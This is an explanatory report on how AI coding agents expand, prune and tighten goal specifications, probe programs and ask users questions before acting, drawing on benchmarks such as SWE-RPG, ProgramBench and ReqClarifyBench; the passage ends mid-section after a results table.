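# How AI agents refine goal specifications before acting, and whether it improves results

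## What an AI agent's goal specification is and how it can be refined before acting

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by acting on an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or a simulated household. Most current agents run a large language model in a loop. The model receives a record of what has happened so far, picks an action, gets back the result and picks again. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formal definition, in which an agent is a mapping from its history of interaction with the environment to its next action. The paper reserves the term for systems that sense or change something outside themselves, so a model that only reasons and then prints an answer does not qualify, however elaborate its reasoning.

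An agent usually starts from a short request that leaves out details. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for photo sharing in an app without mentioning file formats, size limits or permissions. The agent has to settle these points. Its *specification* is its working statement of what must be true when the task is done, including constraints and limits of scope. Its *plan* is the ordered list of steps it intends to take to meet the specification. Piskala calls these the "what" and the "how". Some agents write both down in files, while in others the specification exists only in the choices the agent makes.

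*Deliberation before execution* is any work on the specification or the plan before the agent takes an action that changes its environment. Researchers measure its value by comparing it with *direct execution*, in which the agent starts the task without a separate deliberation phase.

### The OpenRefine whitespace bug

OpenRefine is a program for cleaning up tables of data. When a user imports a file, a tick box (trimStrings in the code) controls whether the program strips spaces from the start and end of each cell. In Data Carpentry's beginner lesson *Importing Data to OpenRefine*, learners leave the box unticked because a later example depends on the leading spaces.

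The lesson uses a file of comma-separated values (CSV), where this works. With tab-separated values (TSV), OpenRefine stripped the spaces whether or not the user had ticked the box. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) includes this bug as task OpenRefine-6609 in a benchmark of 163 coding tasks from real software projects. The request in the benchmark is one sentence: "TSV import incorrectly removes boundary whitespace when trimStrings is disabled." OpenRefine uses a library called Univocity to parse TSV files, and Univocity removes boundary whitespace automatically. The developers' fix adds two lines, one to turn this off for leading spaces and one for trailing spaces.

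The request doesn't mention CSV, but a correct fix must leave CSV import unchanged. This is an *implicit requirement*, a condition that the result must satisfy even though the request doesn't state it. It is easy to violate here because the same class handles both formats, as an agent will see if it opens the code. The release notes in *Changes for 3.4* also list the stripping option as an addition to "the CSV/TSV importer". When Zhou and colleagues tested coding agents, missed implicit requirements were the most common cause of failure.

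A language model drafted the unstated requirements from the bug report, the code and the fix that the developers eventually accepted. A separate agent running on the same model checked the drafts, and two of the researchers reviewed them. The reference answer is therefore what this project's developers did, and other maintainers might have welcomed a broader change. Still, the request describes a problem only with TSV, so the narrow reading is the cautious one.

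### A sound plan for the wrong specification

Classical planning, the branch of AI that studies sequences of actions, explains exactly how a good plan can lead to a bad result. A planning task consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function γ that gives the state resulting from each action in each state where it is possible, a starting state s₀ and a set G of goal states. A plan is executable if each action is possible in the state where it is taken. It is valid if it also ends in a state in G.

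A plan is valid only for a particular set of goal states, G. In their experiments, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues fix G in a hidden file and describe it to the agent in plain language. An agent with a one-line bug report has no such description, so it must construct an approximation, Ĝ. A plan can be valid for Ĝ and still end in a state outside G.

Suppose an agent takes the OpenRefine report to mean that whitespace handling needs changing in every import that uses a separator. It plans to find the importer's TSV and CSV branches, rewrite the whitespace settings in each, and inspect the output. Every step is possible, the order is sensible, and the result meets the agent's specification, but the result is still wrong because CSV import should not have changed.

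If an agent has the right specification but its plan switches off only the removal of leading spaces, one test with a trailing space exposes the mistake. The agent with the wrong specification gets no such warning, because any tests it writes will match its misreading. Piskala advises teams whose code fails validation to ask whether the code or the specification is at fault. This is good advice, but it only helps after a failure.

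### Expanding, pruning and tightening

*Expanding* adds requirements that the request implies but does not state. For the OpenRefine bug, the main one is that CSV import must not change. Another is that TSV import must still strip spaces when the user has ticked the box. Making the TSV branch ignore that option would stop the reported fault but break the feature.

Requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system should do and why, has terms for the difference between the original complaint and these additions. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) separates "achieve" goals, which require a property to hold eventually, from "maintain" goals, which require a property to keep holding. Keeping the spaces in TSV cells is an achieve goal and both additions are maintain goals, probably because people report what is broken and take what works for granted.

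*Pruning* removes requirements or steps that the request does not call for. An agent researching whitespace in OpenRefine may learn that the program defines it in two ways. The mailing-list thread *non-breaking spaces and trim* (fabius pocus, 2022) reports that the import option left a non-breaking space in place, which the program's trim() command later removed. Owen Stephens replied that the import option recognises only the ordinary space and the characters numbered below it, whereas trim() recognises every whitespace character in Unicode. He suspected that the difference was an accident of the code's history. An agent could add "make the two definitions agree" to its specification. That would be a reasonable separate project, but pruning would remove it here because it would alter CSV import and the request does not ask for it.

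Tools that write specifications can produce more detail than a task needs. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes asking Kiro, an Amazon coding tool that drafts requirements before code, to fix a small bug. Kiro produced four "user stories" with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. This is one engineer's experience with a 2025 version of one tool.

Since expanding and pruning both deal with matters that the user never raised, the request's wording cannot settle which of them to apply. Van Lamsweerde gives a criterion for each. A specification is complete, relative to a set of goals, if the specification together with known facts about the domain is enough to prove that every goal will be achieved:

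Specification, Domain ⊢ Goal, for every goal in the set.

A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. If "CSV users see no change" is among the goals, then the requirement to leave CSV alone is pertinent, and unifying the definitions of whitespace is not. Pertinence and completeness are both judged against a list of goals, but van Lamsweerde notes that goals are most often implicit. If nobody lists the goal about CSV users, a specification that ignores them counts as complete. He suggests asking "why" and "how" about each stated requirement. Asking why TSV cells should keep their spaces leads to something like "an import should not alter data unless the user wants it to", which also covers CSV.

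*Tightening* rewrites a vague requirement so that a test or an observer can decide whether the result meets it. For example, "Does not remove whitespace" is vague about which characters and which cells it covers. A test class for the OpenRefine importer has an exact version. One test builds a row from the strings " data1 ", " 3.4 " and " data3 ", turns trimming off and checks that the same strings come back, using commas, tabs and an automatically detected separator in turn. A companion test turns trimming on and checks that the strings come back without their spaces. In van Lamsweerde's terms, tightening moves a requirement from the "soft" goals, which nobody can clearly declare met, towards the "hard" goals, which a verification technique can check. Some of the original meaning can be lost, as in these tests, which cover ordinary spaces but not non-breaking spaces.

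After all three operations, the one-sentence request might become this specification:

1. With trimming off, importing the tab-separated row " data1 ", " 3.4 ", " data3 " yields exactly those cells.
2. With trimming on, the same row yields "data1", "3.4", "data3".
3. CSV import yields the same cells as before the change, under either setting.

### Actions that observe and actions that change things

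An agent can also inspect its environment to refine the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish epistemic actions, which return an observation without changing the environment, from ontic actions, which change it. Reading the importer's source code and searching for tests that involve whitespace are epistemic. Editing the parser settings, deleting a file and sending an email are ontic. Deliberation before execution may include any number of epistemic actions, and it ends with the first ontic one. Some actions are harder to classify because their effects depend on where they run. Running a test suite in a throwaway copy of the project is effectively an observation, but running it against a live database could do real damage.

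An agent will seldom discover a requirement like the one about CSV by thought alone. It has to look at the code to learn that one class handles both formats. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given a large enough budget of calls, an agent that can observe and act can always do at least as well as a planner that receives the task description and must commit to a whole plan, because the agent can fetch the description, make the same plan and carry it out. Real agents fell short of this. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance and 40% when acting step by step, and the acting agents mostly made changes without inspecting the current state. However, a single impossible action ended the attempt, whereas a programmer can usually undo a bad edit.

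### Critics and verifiers

Once an agent has a specification or a plan, a critic or a verifier can check it. A *critic* is a model prompted to find faults, and its judgement can be wrong. A *verifier* is a program, such as a plan validator or a test suite, that checks a plan or result against fixed rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues object to papers on agents that treat a language model's verdict as verification, and point to research showing that such judges are lenient and sensitive to how the question is framed.

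Zhou and colleagues use one of each. They run tests to decide whether an agent has resolved a task. The agent's patch must apply cleanly, the tests that failed before the fix must now pass (roughly an achieve goal), and no test that used to pass may fail (roughly a maintain goal). To decide why an unresolved attempt failed, they ask a language model to read the record and name the earliest stage that went wrong. On a sample of 50 such attempts, the model agreed with the human consensus in 46, which is a good score for a critic but still leaves four wrong diagnoses.

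A verifier can catch only the errors its rules check for. If no test covers CSV files, the test suite will pass a patch that breaks CSV import. A critic reviewing the same patch might or might not flag the problem.

There are several ways to set up a critic. In *self-critique*, the model that wrote a plan criticises it without outside information. In *adversarial review*, a separate agent is instructed to look for reasons the specification or plan will fail. In a *debate*, several agents state their positions, read one another's and revise their own over multiple rounds. *Recombination* builds a new plan from parts of several candidate plans.

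### From goal refinement to agents that write specifications

The oldest of these ideas is goal refinement, which requirements engineers adopted from earlier AI work on breaking problems into smaller ones. In van Lamsweerde's account, an AND-refinement links a goal to subgoals that together are enough to achieve it, and an OR-refinement links a goal to alternatives, any one of which is enough. The three numbered requirements above form an AND-refinement of the goal that OpenRefine should import data as the user has asked. The requirement about TSV cells has its own OR-refinement, since the developer could either turn off Univocity's stripping or replace Univocity with another parser. Omitting an AND branch makes the specification incomplete, while the choice among OR branches mostly belongs in the plan.

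Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024), in *Language models are robotic planners*, had language models write such graphs for a simulated household robot. "Open bathroom window" becomes an AND-refinement with four subgoals: walk to the bathroom, walk to the window, find the window, and open it. GPT-4's output matched a human-written program exactly on 14 of 20 tasks. The researchers had picked those 20 from a set of 201, so the result can't be compared with earlier scores. They had also made the goals more specific by hand before the model planned how to achieve them, for example by rewording "Turn on light" to name a particular lamp in a particular room.

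Research on belief-desire-intention agents similarly distinguishes deliberation, which is choosing which goals to commit to, from means-ends reasoning, which is finding a way to reach them. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, desires it could pursue and intentions it has committed to. This report uses "deliberation" more broadly, to include work on the plan. Researchers have also studied how often an agent should stop to reconsider its commitments.

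Language-model agents carry out these steps in ordinary text. Early prompting methods had the model write out a plan, or reason aloud between actions. Newer coding tools put the specification in its own document. Kiro, as Böckeler describes it, goes from requirements to design to a task list, and GitHub's spec-kit has similar stages, with a person reviewing each one. When Böckeler tried spec-kit, it researched the existing code during planning and wrote accurate notes on the classes it found, but the agent then treated those notes as a description of new work and generated the same classes again.

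In that case, better notes did not lead to better code, so researchers have to ask two separate questions. The first is whether deliberation improves the specification, meaning that after thinking, reading or criticism, the agent's statement of the task is closer to what the user wants. Researchers can check this against a reference list of requirements like the one in SWE-RPG. The second is whether a better specification improves the result. To test this, researchers change the specification, keep the agent the same and compare *resolve rates*, the share of tasks in which the final result passes every test. Ideally the comparison is also *compute-matched*, meaning that the baseline may use as many tokens or dollars as the method under test. Neither answer implies the other, because an agent can write down that CSV import must not change and then change it, and an agent that never considers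 CSV can happen to edit only the TSV branch and pass every test.

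## Finding the requirements a request leaves unstated

To find out where coding agents go wrong, Zhou and colleagues ran three of them (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) on SWE-RPG, the benchmark that contains the OpenRefine bug. Its 163 tasks come from 31 Java and Python projects. They paired each agent with six language models and gave every combination two attempts at each task. The average resolve rate was 31.5%, and the best combination, OpenCode with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, reached 49.7%. In 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of those that failed, the main failure was in clarifying the requirements or planning the change.

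The requests average about 300 words, far more than the single sentence about TSV files, yet they leave out an average of 4.5 points that matter for the implementation. To classify these points, the researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers at large technology companies. They asked what the engineers need to know before they start and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. The answers gave six categories:

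| Category | What it concerns | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | What the change should and should not do | 1.21 |
| Business semantics | What terms and rules mean in the application's field | 0.60 |
| Technical context | The surrounding technology that the change must work with | 0.72 |
| Interfaces and protocols | How other code or systems call the new code | 0.99 |
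| Code structure and naming | Where the code belongs and what its parts are called | 0.47 |
| Data-structure semantics | What the fields and values in the data mean | 0.54 |

The requirement to leave CSV import alone concerns functional intent, the kind of requirement on which agents were most reliable. They did worse on interfaces, code structure and data, which mostly depend on how a project already does things. Codex's records covered only 42.0% of the points about code structure and 41.9% of the points about data structures.

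### Assigning each failure to a stage

The language model GPT-5.6-Sol diagnosed the failed runs using the task, the reference requirements and plan, and a shortened record of the agent's work. It could attribute each failure to requirements, planning, coding, or another cause such as a timeout. Across combinations of agent and model, requirement failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, coding failures 7.4% to 37.4%, and planning failures 5.5% to 17.8%.

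This after-the-fact diagnosis doesn't show that more deliberation would have prevented the failures. Because the model labels each failure by the earliest stage that went wrong, a run in which the agent misread the task and would also have written faulty code counts only as a requirement failure, even though fixing the misreading would not have made the run succeed.

With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex resolved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%. Codex failed on requirements in 26.4% of its runs, compared with 40.5% for Claude Code. It lost nearly all of that advantage later because it failed at coding in another 23.9% of its runs, compared with only 7.4% for Claude Code.

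For plans, the judging model found the right place to edit in 79.7% of the relevant checks on Claude Code's records and in 43.8% of those on OpenCode's. Yet OpenCode's average resolve rate was slightly higher, at 33.0% against 32.8%. Perhaps OpenCode's agents decided more than they wrote down. If so, a record of an agent's work doesn't reliably show what its specification contained.

Researchers could measure how much the missing requirements hurt the agents' results by giving agents those requirements and rerunning the tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not do this, and they describe recovering implicit requirements as a candidate for improvement. The closest they came was a check while building the benchmark, in which a coding agent received each step of a reference plan and tried to reproduce the matching part of the developers' fix. If it failed, another agent revised the step. A detailed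 enough plan can therefore lead an agent to the right code, but the agents that wrote and revised these plans could see the developers' fix.

### A benchmark where the requirements are in a running program

In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a separate stage for finding requirements before the coding stage and measured how many more tests the finished programs passed. They took their tasks from a benchmark that Yang, Lieret and colleagues introduced in *ProgramBench* (2026).

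In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write a new program, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. It has no internet access or source code, and the file permissions let it run the original program but not read it. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task, compare the new program's output, exit codes and effects on files with the original's.

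The documentation describes only part of what the program does, and the rest consists of implicit requirements. The agent can discover these by *probing*, which means running the program on inputs of its choice, such as a combination of two options. Yang and colleagues call the program a "comprehensive but opaque oracle" because it contains all the expected behaviour, but the agent sees only what it thinks to trigger.

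In the original experiments, none of nine models fully resolved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, "almost resolved" 3.0% of tasks, meaning it passed at least 95% of the tests. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported the first full solution within a week. GPT-5.5 had solved the task at two reasoning settings, using C at one and Python at the other. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting fully resolved 0.5% of tasks and almost resolved 13.5%. These scores date from May 2026 and don't measure what the newest models can do.

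Full resolution is also a very strict standard, because one failed test out of hundreds is enough to miss it. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* (2026) argues that some tests cover behaviour that an agent could not reasonably find. Its example is seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, whose tests use two subcommands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent. The agent that wrote the tests had access to the source code, but the agent doing the task would have to guess the subcommands' names. Yang and colleagues report the conflicting result that an audit of all 200 tasks found no such tests. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by using the average share of tests passed as their main measure, because a few impossible tests would lower that average with or without a specification stage.

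### How SpecFirst works

Chen and colleagues explain the need for a separate stage with gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. It has a large library of functions in groups such as "math" and "net", and its short README file mentions few of them. Three runs without a specification stage went wrong in different ways:

- An agent using the model Qwen3.6-35B mostly probed the functions that the README mentions and left other groups largely unchecked.
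- An agent using GPT-5.5 obtained the full list of groups on its fourth turn. Over the remaining 25 turns it never referred to six of them again, and its program left them out. This caused 126 tests to fail.
- Another run with Qwen3.6-35B read the correct definition of a function called Seq early on, but wrote a different version on turn 57. Over the next 140 turns the agent reworked that part of the program five times without going back to the documentation. As a result, 25 of the 43 tests involving Seq failed.

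Only the agent that stuck to the README failed to find the requirements. The other two found them but then lost track of them, which is a reason to write requirements down as well as look for more.

SpecFirst divides the work between a *spec agent*, which studies the program, and a coding agent, which builds the new one. Both use the same language model. The spec agent reads the documentation and then runs the program from an ordinary command line. After each run it looks at the normal output, the error output and the exit code (the number by which a program signals success or failure), and uses them to choose what to try next. It makes four kinds of probe:

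- *Boundary inputs*, such as empty input, very long strings and special characters, show where the program's accepted range ends.
- *Error paths* include malformed input, missing arguments and conflicting options. The agent records the exact message and exit code for each.
- *Combinations of flags* (command-line options) show interactions that the documentation leaves out because it describes each flag separately.
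- *Output-format probes* compare the results of similar inputs to settle details such as the order of fields, the characters between them and the treatment of spaces.

The first three mainly expand the specification with behaviour that the documentation omits. The probes of output format mostly tighten it.

The spec agent writes its findings to a file called SPEC.md under six headings: overview, flags, input, output format, error patterns and edge cases. For gomplate, one edge case is that the program rejects the inline-text option when the user combines it with the file-reading option. The agent has to cover these six topics, but it chooses the wording and how to find the information.

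The spec agent also decides when the specification is complete. Chen and colleagues had no independent test of completeness, so they only limited each run to 1,000 turns and six hours. Most runs ended well before either limit. If the agent tries to finish without writing the file, the system makes it continue, up to eight times.

The coding agent then receives the documentation, the original program and SPEC.md. It does not see the spec agent's reasoning or raw probe output, which keeps the material short. It can still run the original program if the specification is unclear. In the baseline, the same kind of coding agent receives only the documentation and the program. In both setups, agents may not look up the original source code or decompile the program, and an automated judge gives a score of zero to any run that breaks this rule.

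The baseline agent already deliberates to some extent, typically spending 11 to 20 turns probing before writing any code. The experiment compares this informal probing with a dedicated stage that ends in a written document.

### The effect on the finished programs

SpecFirst raised the average share of tests passed for all four models that Chen and colleagues tried:

| Model | Without a specification stage | SpecFirst | Relative gain | Tasks better / worse / equal | Cost per task |
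|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 21.3% | 130 / 58 / 12 | $2.56 → $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 14.1% | 121 / 67 / 12 | $2.03 → $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 59.0% | 65.1% | 10.4% | 150 / 38 / 12 | $2.54 → $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 6.9% | 119 / 69 / 12 | $0.35 → $0.53 |

The relative gains of 6.9% to 21.3% equal 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. All four gains are statistically significant and come from a large and varied set of programs. Still, SpecFirst did worse than the baseline on 38 tasks with GPT-5.5 and on 69 with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these worse results are probably due to chance, since the same agent's results can vary between attempts.

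The gain was more striking in the number of nearly finished programs. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%, and the share that passed at least 95% rose from 1.5% to 6.5% (from 3 programs to 13). Someone who wants a usable replacement for a program may care more about these figures than about the average.

Chen and colleagues emphasise the results on the 29 hardest tasks, where GPT-5.5 went from 30.8% to 40.0% of tests passed. On the 28 easy tasks it gained only about five points. The other three models instead gained the most percentage points on the easy tasks. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, rose from 49.7% to 57.4% on easy tasks and from 21.0% to 21.9% on hard ones. This may be because a weaker model cannot build a complicated program even with a good description of it. The pattern may also be partly noise, since each of these groups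 has fewer than 30 tasks.

To check whether the spec agent learned more about the programs, the researchers recorded which lines of the original code ran during probing. This *probing coverage* was 49.2% to 55.1% for the baseline and 58.3% to 60.3% for SpecFirst's two agents together. Nearly all of SpecFirst's coverage came from the spec agent, which reached 54.9% to 58.3% alone. The hidden tests run an average of 79.7% of the lines, so they probably exercise much behaviour that neither agent triggered.

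Coverage is a limited measure of understanding, because a line of code may behave differently on other inputs and an agent can see an output without grasping the rule behind it. Qwen3.6-35B with SpecFirst exercised 58.3% of the code and passed 31.4% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 without it exercised 55.1% and passed 59.0%. The ability to build the program evidently matters far more than a few points of coverage.

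The specification also changed how the coding agent worked. In the four GPT-5.5 runs that Chen and colleagues illustrate, the agent starts writing code earlier when it has SPEC.md. Across the experiment, it needed 2 to 9 turns to orient itself, and the finished programs were 7% to 29% longer. GPT-5.5 also did much less probing of its own in the coding stage, where its coverage was only 31.2%. Less probing saves effort if the specification is right, but it gives the agent fewer chances to notice an error in it.

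### The format and cost of the specification

Chen and colleagues compared three specification formats on 50 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. One of them, OpenSpec, is a formal template that marks each requirement with words such as "must" or "should" and adds worked scenarios. The model passed 55.9% of the tests without a specification, 60.7% when the spec agent could organise the document as it liked, 61.7% with OpenSpec, and 62.6% with the six headings.

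Having a written specification in any format thus accounted for 4.8 of the 6.7 points gained, and the choice of format for at most 1.9. The researchers call the 50 tasks a random sample, but the baseline score is well above the 39.1% that the same model reached on all 200 tasks, and even above its average on the easy tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the small differences between formats are weak evidence that the six headings are best.

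The specification stage raised the total cost by 48% to 130%. For GPT-5.4-mini, it added 18 cents per task, and the coding stage became 17% cheaper because the agent had less to work out. For GPT-5.5, it added $3.31 per task, and the spec agent cost more than the coding agent. The choice of model mattered more than the specification stage. GPT-5.5 without a specification stage cost $2.54 per task and passed 59.0% of the tests, while Qwen3.5-397B with one cost $3.79 and passed 40.8%.

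### Where the remaining failures came from

Chen and colleagues took 50 failed tests at random from the SpecFirst runs and compared each with SPEC.md and the finished code. In 20 of them (40%), the specification was at fault:

- In 5 cases (10%) SPEC.md did not mention the behaviour at all.
- In 2 cases (4%) it described the behaviour wrongly, for example by naming the wrong output channel for a message.
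- In 13 cases (26%) it was too imprecise. It might say that invalid input produces an error without giving the exit code. The coding agent then had to guess, and chose 1 where the test expected 2.

In most of these cases, the spec agent had found the behaviour but had not described it precisely enough. Probing for new features would do little for these cases, because the agent needed to make its existing requirements more precise.

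In another 26 cases (52%), SPEC.md was correct and complete but the code did not follow it. Some programs rejected a subcommand listed in their help text, or accepted a flag that had no effect. The last 4 failures (8%) came from the test environment.

With only 50 cases, the share of failures due to faulty code could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 66%, so the sample does not establish that coding errors outnumber specification errors. The sample also excludes the failures that SpecFirst prevented at the specification stage, many of which were presumably failures to find or remember a requirement.

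This may be why requirement failures are so much more prominent in SWE-RPG, where the agents had no separate specification stage. The difference between the studies' methods could explain it equally well. Zhou and colleagues attribute failure to the earliest mistake in a whole run, while Chen and colleagues trace the causes of individual failed tests, and a single misunderstanding can make dozens of tests fail.

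### Whether extra computation explains the gain

SpecFirst uses two agents where the baseline uses one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation might explain the improvement. However, no baseline run reached the limit of 1,000 turns. Every agent stopped on its own, after a median of 22 to 177 turns depending on the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that giving the baseline more compute would not have helped.

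The evidence shows only that raising a limit no run reached would change nothing. There are other ways to give the baseline more compute. A researcher could run it twice and keep the program that matches the original on more inputs, or have a new agent look for differences between the finished code and the original program and fix them. SpecFirst itself gets more work out of a model that would otherwise have stopped, because it starts the model again with a different task. Early stopping therefore reflects the agent's instructions as well as the limits of its understanding.

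The public scores are some evidence that more computation would help. In the list that Doroshenko published, GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting, using the benchmark's standard agent, passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of tasks. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same model at the lower "high" setting reached that threshold on 1.5% of tasks without SpecFirst and 6.5% with it. Raising the reasoning setting is a simple way to use more computation, and it was associated with a larger improvement than adding the specification stage, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

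Spending more does not guarantee a better program. In the original ProgramBench experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per task and "almost resolved" 1.6% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 per task and "almost resolved" 3.0%. But this compares different models, whereas the objection to SpecFirst concerns the same model with a larger budget.

SpecFirst as a whole clearly beats the ordinary agent, but with GPT-5.5 it also costs $5.85 per task instead of $2.54. Chen and colleagues did not run a compute-matched baseline, so the experiment cannot separate the value of the written specification from the value of the additional work. The gomplate runs make it plausible that the document itself helps, since an agent that can reread a list of functions is less likely to omit six groups of them. A direct test would give a second agent the same budget for probing and coding without having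 it write a specification first.

### Probing a program that needs to change

Probing works unusually well in ProgramBench because the original program is correct by definition, so the copy must match its behavior. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method would extend to anything an agent can query, such as a running web service, and that most maintenance and migration work offers something to query. They tested it only on command-line programs that always give the same output for the same input.

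A bug fix starts from a program that is only partly wrong, so an agent can run the program to find what already works. Before changing OpenRefine, for example, it could import the same row of padded cells as CSV and as TSV, with trimming on and off. It would find that TSV cells lose their spaces even with trimming off, which is the reported bug, and that the other three cases match the option's label. The agent could then write those three into its specification as behaviour to preserve. This would take only a few harmless imports and would recover the CSV requirement missing from the bug report.

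The same method would be less conclusive about non-breaking spaces, because a probe could not show whether the developers meant the import option to leave them in place. An agent that treated every observed behaviour as a requirement would preserve old mistakes along with the features people rely on.

Other requirements do not show up in a program's behaviour. Running OpenRefine would not reveal where its developers expect new code to go or how they name their classes, so an agent would have to read the source. Fifty of the SWE-RPG tasks call for new features, which have no existing behaviour to observe, although the features around them do. If a requirement depends on a preference the user has never written down, the agent can only guess or ask.

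## Asking the user questions and getting a plan approved

In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, the developer Roland Leth (2026) describes deciding where to store the user's list of categories in Reckon, an app built with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent proposed the app's settings, which is the obvious place and works on one device. Leth then asked about two devices. Because settings do not sync, the list moved into the app's main data model, which then needed extra features such as a way to mark categories as deleted and a step that creates the first ones.

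Both designs fitted the request. An agent could have worked out by thinking longer that settings do not sync, but not whether this user cared. If two specifications fit all the evidence an agent can reach, it has to ask which one the user wants, because by reasoning further it can at best estimate which one most people would want.

### The value of a question

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the agent's choice by more than the question costs:

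Value of asking = expected result of choosing after the answer − expected result of the best choice without it − cost of asking

Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 30% chance that the user wants categories to sync. If so, storing them in the settings would require 120 minutes of rework. Using the data model would waste 20 minutes if syncing isn't needed.

| Choice | Loss if the user wants syncing (30%) | Loss if not (70%) | Expected loss |
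|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 120 minutes | 0 | 36 minutes |
| Data model | 0 | 20 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Ask, then choose | 0 | 0 | 0, plus the cost of asking |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should use the data model, with an expected loss of 14 minutes. A reliable answer would therefore save 14 minutes on average. If the user takes two minutes to reply, asking saves a net 12 minutes. If work would stop for an hour until the user came back, the agent should use the data model and state its assumption.

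The 120 minutes of rework hardly matter here because the agent has a safe alternative. Asking is also less useful if the agent is already nearly sure what the user wants. With a 1% chance that the user wants syncing, the expected loss from using the settings is 1.2 minutes, which is less than the time a reply takes. Unhelpful replies also make asking less useful. If half of them amount to "whatever you think", the expected saving from a reply falls from 14 minutes to 7.

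An agent can also answer many questions more easily by looking up the facts than by asking the user. Baumann's *plan mode*, a revision to the instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, keeps a line telling the agent to remove unknowns by "discovering facts, not by asking the user". For example, the agent can find out for itself whether settings sync, but whether they should sync is a question for the user.

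### Questions to three kinds of simulated user

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find out what a user wants. Its benchmark, ReqClarifyBench, has 341 tasks (140 games, 101 websites and 100 small apps). The requests average 13 tokens, or about ten words. The full requirement documents behind them average 2,380 tokens and contain 193 separate requirements.

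The researchers took tasks from three existing benchmarks. For each task, a language model assembled the requirement document from material such as project descriptions, scoring rubrics, reference code and tests, and cited its evidence for every requirement. Two of the researchers checked the documents, and a model then reduced each one to a short request that kept only the main aim.

The model under test sees the short request, asks questions for up to 20 rounds, decides when to stop and writes its own requirement document. GPT-5.6-Sol plays the user and answers from the full document. It takes on one of three characters, which the researchers based on real conversations between developers and coding agents:

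- The *expert nitpicker* gives accurate, detailed answers and has stable goals.
- The *vague requester* speaks in broad terms and leaves many details open.
- The *mind changer* revises the requirements as the conversation goes on.

A question counts as effective if it clarifies at least one requirement in the full document. A judging model gives each of the original requirements 1 if the finished document covers it, 0 if it omits it and −1 if it contradicts it. The alignment score is the average of these values.

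| Model | Effective questions | Alignment, expert | Alignment, vague | Alignment, mind changer | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 19.6% | 0.842 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.727 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.7% | 0.720 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.577 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.6% | 0.618 | 0.471 | 0.474 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 0.610 | 0.434 | 0.450 | 0.498 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 33.4% | 0.442 | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.357 |
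| Qwen3-235B | 32.3% | 0.424 | 0.197 | 0.226 | 0.282 |

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best documents for every kind of user, yet it had the lowest rate of effective questions. This is partly because the rate measures the share of a model's questions that are useful, so it falls when the model keeps asking after the easy answers have run out. With the vague user, GPT-5.6-Sol typically asked questions for 14 or 15 rounds, and only 8.0% of them were effective. Gemini-3.1-Pro usually stopped after two or three rounds with every kind of user. Its questions were more productive on average, but it asked for much less.

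With the expert, both models stopped after two or three rounds, so persistence does not explain those results. Gemini-3.1-Pro's questions clarified an average of 3.5 requirements each, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.6-Sol's, yet GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a far better document. Chen, Zhong and colleagues conclude that turning answers into an accurate document is a separate skill from asking good questions. GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the best documents when it could not ask anything, so it is evidently good at guessing what such software normally needs. It may also have asked more questions per round, or understood the simulated user easily because the same model played the user.

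None of these scores takes the user's time into account, so the benchmark measures the benefit of asking but sets its cost in the formula above to zero. A person would probably give up if they had to sit through 15 rounds in which more than nine out of ten questions achieved nothing.

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5 inside Claude Code and GPT-5.6-Sol inside Codex. Both models asked effective questions more often in these coding tools than on their own, but wrote worse documents. With the expert user, alignment fell by 15.2% for Claude and 24.0% for GPT. Chen, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the model write the requirements on its own and then passing them to the coding tool.

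### Separating the document from the answers

An agent that asks questions before coding both gets new information and writes its requirements down. Chen, Zhong and colleagues separated these two effects by having Codex, running GPT-5.6-Sol, write code from three inputs: the bare request, a requirement document the model had written alone, and one it had written after questioning the user. They scored the results by each source benchmark's own method.

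| Tasks | Bare request | Document written alone | Document written after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

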